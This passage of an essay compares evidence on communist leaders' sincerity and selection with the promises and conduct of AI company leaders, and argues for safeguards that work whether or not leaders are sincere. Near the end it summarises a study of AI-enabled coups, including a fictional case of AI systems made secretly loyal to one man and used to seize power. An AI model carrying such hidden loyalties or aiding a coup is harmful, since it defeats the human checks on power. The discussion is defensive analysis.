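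Kung and Chen reported that provinces run by alternates had about 3 per cent higher excess procurement and an excess death rate about 1.11 per thousand higher. In a province of 30 million, that would mean about 33,000 more deaths a year. They calculated that rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate, and concluded that careers mattered more than ideology.

These figures are no longer safe to use. Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao challenged the study in a 2014 article. The *American Political Science Review*, which published the original, later warned in its *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the study may have misreported some of its statistical models and miscalculated some of its indicators. Such errors would make the core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can settle the matter by redoing the calculations.

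Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used a stricter design. He compared the full members and alternates ranked closest to the line between the two groups, since these men should have been much alike apart from their status. The gap in procurement near the line was three times the average gap. This gives the theory some support, but Kung also co-wrote the original study, and both studies cover the same officials.

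Even if the result is sound, it concerns incentives rather than selection, because an ambitious alternate might have taken less grain once promoted. Selection requires the party to promote the zealous and remove the cautious, and Mao did some of this. Fan and colleagues note that he raised Ke Qingshi, an enthusiastic supporter of the Leap, to the Politburo, while Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, lost his post.

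He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, tried to separate the two effects at the county level, using data from about 1,400 counties. In 1957 and 1958 the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them government employees. Counties with more victims later exaggerated their harvests more, gave up more grain and lost more people to the famine. To test whether the purge was the cause, He and Wu compared counties that the communists had captured slightly earlier or later in the civil war. Those captured later had more purge victims and then more famine deaths.

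He and Wu found no sign that the purge increased turnover among county party secretaries or led to the appointment of secretaries from particular backgrounds. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from frightened officials who kept their jobs rather than from worse replacements.

### Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev

Khrushchev and Deng both fought aggressively for power, then governed far less violently than Stalin and Mao had. Khrushchev helped bring about Beria's arrest and execution, but he released political prisoners and let the rivals he defeated in 1957 live. Deng ended Mao's mass campaigns, though he sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989. Ruthlessness towards rivals therefore does not reliably predict how many people a ruler will kill, and a struggle for power can favour leaders who are ruthless towards rivals without favouring those who will kill the most people.

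The blog post *Careerists and Ideologues in China's Great Leap Famine* (2011) offers a tentative explanation for why milder rulers might follow a tyrant. A dictator who demands constant proof of loyalty punishes people with principles, because they sometimes disagree with him, and promotes careerists who will say anything. When he dies, the careerists choose a successor who will protect their comforts and leave them in peace. This could explain why belief weakened along with terror in the Soviet Union. But the explanation assumes that the careerists chose the successor, while Torigian's evidence suggests that Khrushchev and Deng largely imposed themselves.

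Gorbachev is the clearest exception, since he reached the top and then refused to kill on the scale needed to save the system. He didn't have to win a ruthless struggle for power, because his colleagues chose him in 1985 without a contested vote. By then officials rose by pleasing their patrons and waiting for older leaders to die, which gave ruthless people less of an advantage. One exception would not refute the argument, since 22 of the 100 survivors in the numerical example are not ruthless.

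### Whether power changes people

Hayek opened his chapter with Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but Acton's idea is an alternative to Hayek's own. If power corrupts, even a leader chosen by lot will become cruel, and choosing leaders carefully will not help for long.

If the struggle for power selected ruthless leaders, they should have been ruthless before they won it, rather than made so by holding it. Stalin had former tsarist officers shot at Tsaritsyn in 1918, several years before he led the party, which supports selection. Kotkin gives more weight to change, arguing that building and running a dictatorship made Stalin the man he became. Khrushchev needed his colleagues' votes in the 1950s, but at a meeting in August 1964 he told an official to stick a memorandum in a deputy premier's nose. Power may have changed him, or he may have stopped hiding contempt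 he already felt.

The early Bolsheviks are a better test, because some of them showed scruples and then lost them. In November 1917 five members of the Central Committee, including Zinoviev, Kamenev and Rykov, resigned because Lenin would not share power with other socialist parties. They warned that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only by political terror. They soon came back, although Hayek's reasoning implies that such people should have dropped out and left power to more ruthless men. Less than a year after resigning, Zinoviev was in charge of Petrograd when its secret police shot hundreds of hostages.

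## What the record implies for trusting AI leaders' intentions

Zinoviev resigned in protest at one-party rule, but within a year he was running a city under it. His protest may well have been sincere, but it was a poor guide to what he would do with power. The leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies now ask for similar trust. They expect to build machines that outperform people at most kinds of work, and they promise to use them for everyone's benefit.

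### What the companies promised

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It promised to use any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious rival that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI judges for itself which rivals qualify, much as communist leaders decided for themselves when the transition to communism was complete.

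OpenAI's nonprofit form gave outsiders something firmer to rely on. According to *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, which criticized the company's later restructuring, the founders chose this form because it legally required them to put the public ahead of investors. OpenAI then needed far more money than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and in 2024 it proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would lose control. It backed down after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general that the nonprofit would control the new company and own a large part of it.

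OpenAI's restructuring went through in October 2025 without the cap on returns, and Microsoft now owns 27 per cent of the company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings, and removed the last references to safety in 2025. OpenAI answered that the new wording served the same goal, and it still uses safety language on its website. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* says the principles OpenAI published in 2026 mostly replace "we commit" with suggestions for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* still says the company does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". The company has kept that goal but loosened the commitments that outsiders could hold it to.

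Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, made a promise that was easier to check. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026, explaining that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as "hard commitments". It also promised risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

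Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The change is weak evidence about motive, because a company that cared only about revenue would have dropped its commitment to pause, and so would one that sincerely thought the world was safer with a careful company in the lead. Lenin's retreat to markets in 1921 is ambiguous about his motives for the same reason.

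### What the founders wrote in private

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and later started a competing AI company. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The case made public some of the founders' emails and private notes.

Many of the most revealing documents date from 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a possible for-profit company. That September, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, reminded Musk and Altman in writing that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. He also told Altman that he could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.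 Sutskever asked this after working with both men for almost two years, much as Bukharin could not tell what Stalin believed after knowing him for more than twenty.

In a private journal that autumn, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars, and wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. He also worried that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and converted it three months later, the statement would have been a lie. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the journal out of context.

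A journal is better evidence of intentions than an email because its author has no reader to persuade. But Brockman was writing about money, Musk and the company's legal form. He could have wanted a billion dollars and also wanted AGI to benefit everyone, so the entries show mixed motives rather than cynicism about the goal. They do suggest he was considering a for-profit company while OpenAI still presented itself as a nonprofit. The lawyers chose these passages from a much larger record, as Pipes did with Lenin's papers. Musk's emails show him seeking majority ownership and control, so he was not simply defending the charity.

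The trial did not settle what the founders had intended. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The jurors therefore did not consider whether the founders had broken their promises, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

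### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders began to question one another's intentions in public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, opposed any "handover" of society.

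Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

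Everyone in this quarrel had something to gain from it. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its rivals were competing for the same customers and facing the same public backlash against AI. The account of what people at Anthropic thought comes from unnamed sources, and a slide from a product pitch is little better evidence than a speech.

Giving up money would be somewhat better evidence. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they do, they are probably not greedy. But Molotov died with only 500 roubles saved, and that did not show how he had used power.

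### An argument for safeguards that do not rely on sincerity

The history of communist rule supports a simple argument about anyone who might gain great power:

1. Outsiders can seldom verify that a leader is sincere.
2. A sincere leader can change.
3. The next leader may not be sincere.
4. A sincere leader can do great harm.
5. Safeguards should therefore work whether or not the leader is sincere.

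Historians still disagree about Lenin's sincerity a century after his death, even though they can read many of his secret papers. Outsiders know much less about the people who run AI companies, and courts have not made most of their private papers public.

In an 1887 letter reproduced in Econlib's *The Acton Creighton Correspondence*, Lord Acton wrote that any presumption historians make about rulers should be "against holders of power, increasing as the power increases". People can also start to act differently without becoming worse in character. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a country, suggests that many leaders would never plan to take power but might do so if an easy opportunity arose.

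Some invented numbers show why successors matter. Suppose five companies each have three chief executives over the next twenty years, and each of these fifteen people has a 90 per cent chance of never abusing their power. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody abuses it is:

0.9^15 = about 21 per cent

Now suppose that outside checks would stop four abuses out of five. Each leader's chance of doing harm falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and the probability that none of them does any becomes:

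0.98^15 = about 74 per cent

Choosing leaders who were 98 per cent reliable would work equally well, but only if somebody could identify them. The struggle for the top job may also favour ruthless people, as it sometimes did in communist parties, which would make the average leader less reliable than the average founder.

Forethought imagines how a well-meaning person might do great harm. Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a government AI project, fears that officials at the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Reeves could have had an honest reason for every step, though the story is not evidence that such a coup will happen.

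In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatical certainty drove eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including those of Stalin and Mao. They warn that "AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia", using "aligned" as AI researchers do, to mean that a system does what its operators intend. One reader replied that the remedy should be to keep decision-makers accountable to the people they affect, because somebody would have to decide which beliefs counted as fanatical. Another thought that longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, could produce its own fanatics, since a nearly infinite future benefit might seem to justify anything. Bolsheviks could have reasoned the same way about the classless society.

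Even a safeguard that does not depend on the leader's sincerity depends on the sincerity of whoever enforces it. Stalin's 1936 constitution promised many rights, but he was able to ignore it because nobody had the power to enforce it. Safeguards therefore need people who can refuse the leader and survive.

AI could make it easier to replace the people who carry out a leader's orders. Stalin needed thousands of policemen to carry out the Great Terror, and the hardliners' coup of August 1991 failed partly because few officials would fight for it. Forethought argues that soldiers' and officials' reluctance to obey unlawful orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that a leader with loyal AI systems would not need their consent. Its proposals include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having independent auditors search them for secret loyalties, and buying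 military AI from several suppliers. It also proposes security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives. It acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these measures, but thinks they would deter people who would seize power only if it were easy.

### How AI companies differ from ruling parties

In a reply to readers of the essay on fanaticism, one of its writers argues that the horrors of communist rule were foreseeable, because placing all power in a vanguard party and removing institutional checks were core features of Marxism-Leninism. AI companies have no such doctrine, and none has claimed the right to run a one-party state. They operate under laws they did not write, and voters can replace the governments that regulate them.

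Courts and officials have already had some effect. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control after talks with two attorneys general. Musk also brought a case of a kind that no court in Moscow could have heard against Stalin. He asked for the removal of Altman and Brockman, and if he had won, the defendants might have had to pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026).

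Investors and employees also limit what a chief executive can do, but they do not always strengthen safeguards. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but could not use it against people whose work and money the company needed. Competition makes it harder for any one company to dominate, but Anthropic also gave it as one reason for dropping its pause.

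A leader's intentions matter most where the rules are weak, as Jones and Olken's finding that individual rulers affect growth mainly in autocracies suggests. Many of the AI companies' safety policies are still voluntary, so someone has to decide whether to delay a profitable model when no law requires it, and a sincere leader is more likely to do so. Even an insincere leader may find it damaging to break a public promise, as Skinner argued about Bolingbroke. OpenAI's critics, for example, have used its Charter against it. But a company can rewrite its promises, and Anthropic revised its policy three more times between April and May 2026, according to its published version list.

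In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If rivals kept to such an agreement, no company could excuse a broken promise by saying that others were racing ahead. But the companies would need a reliable measure of ability and someone to enforce the limits.
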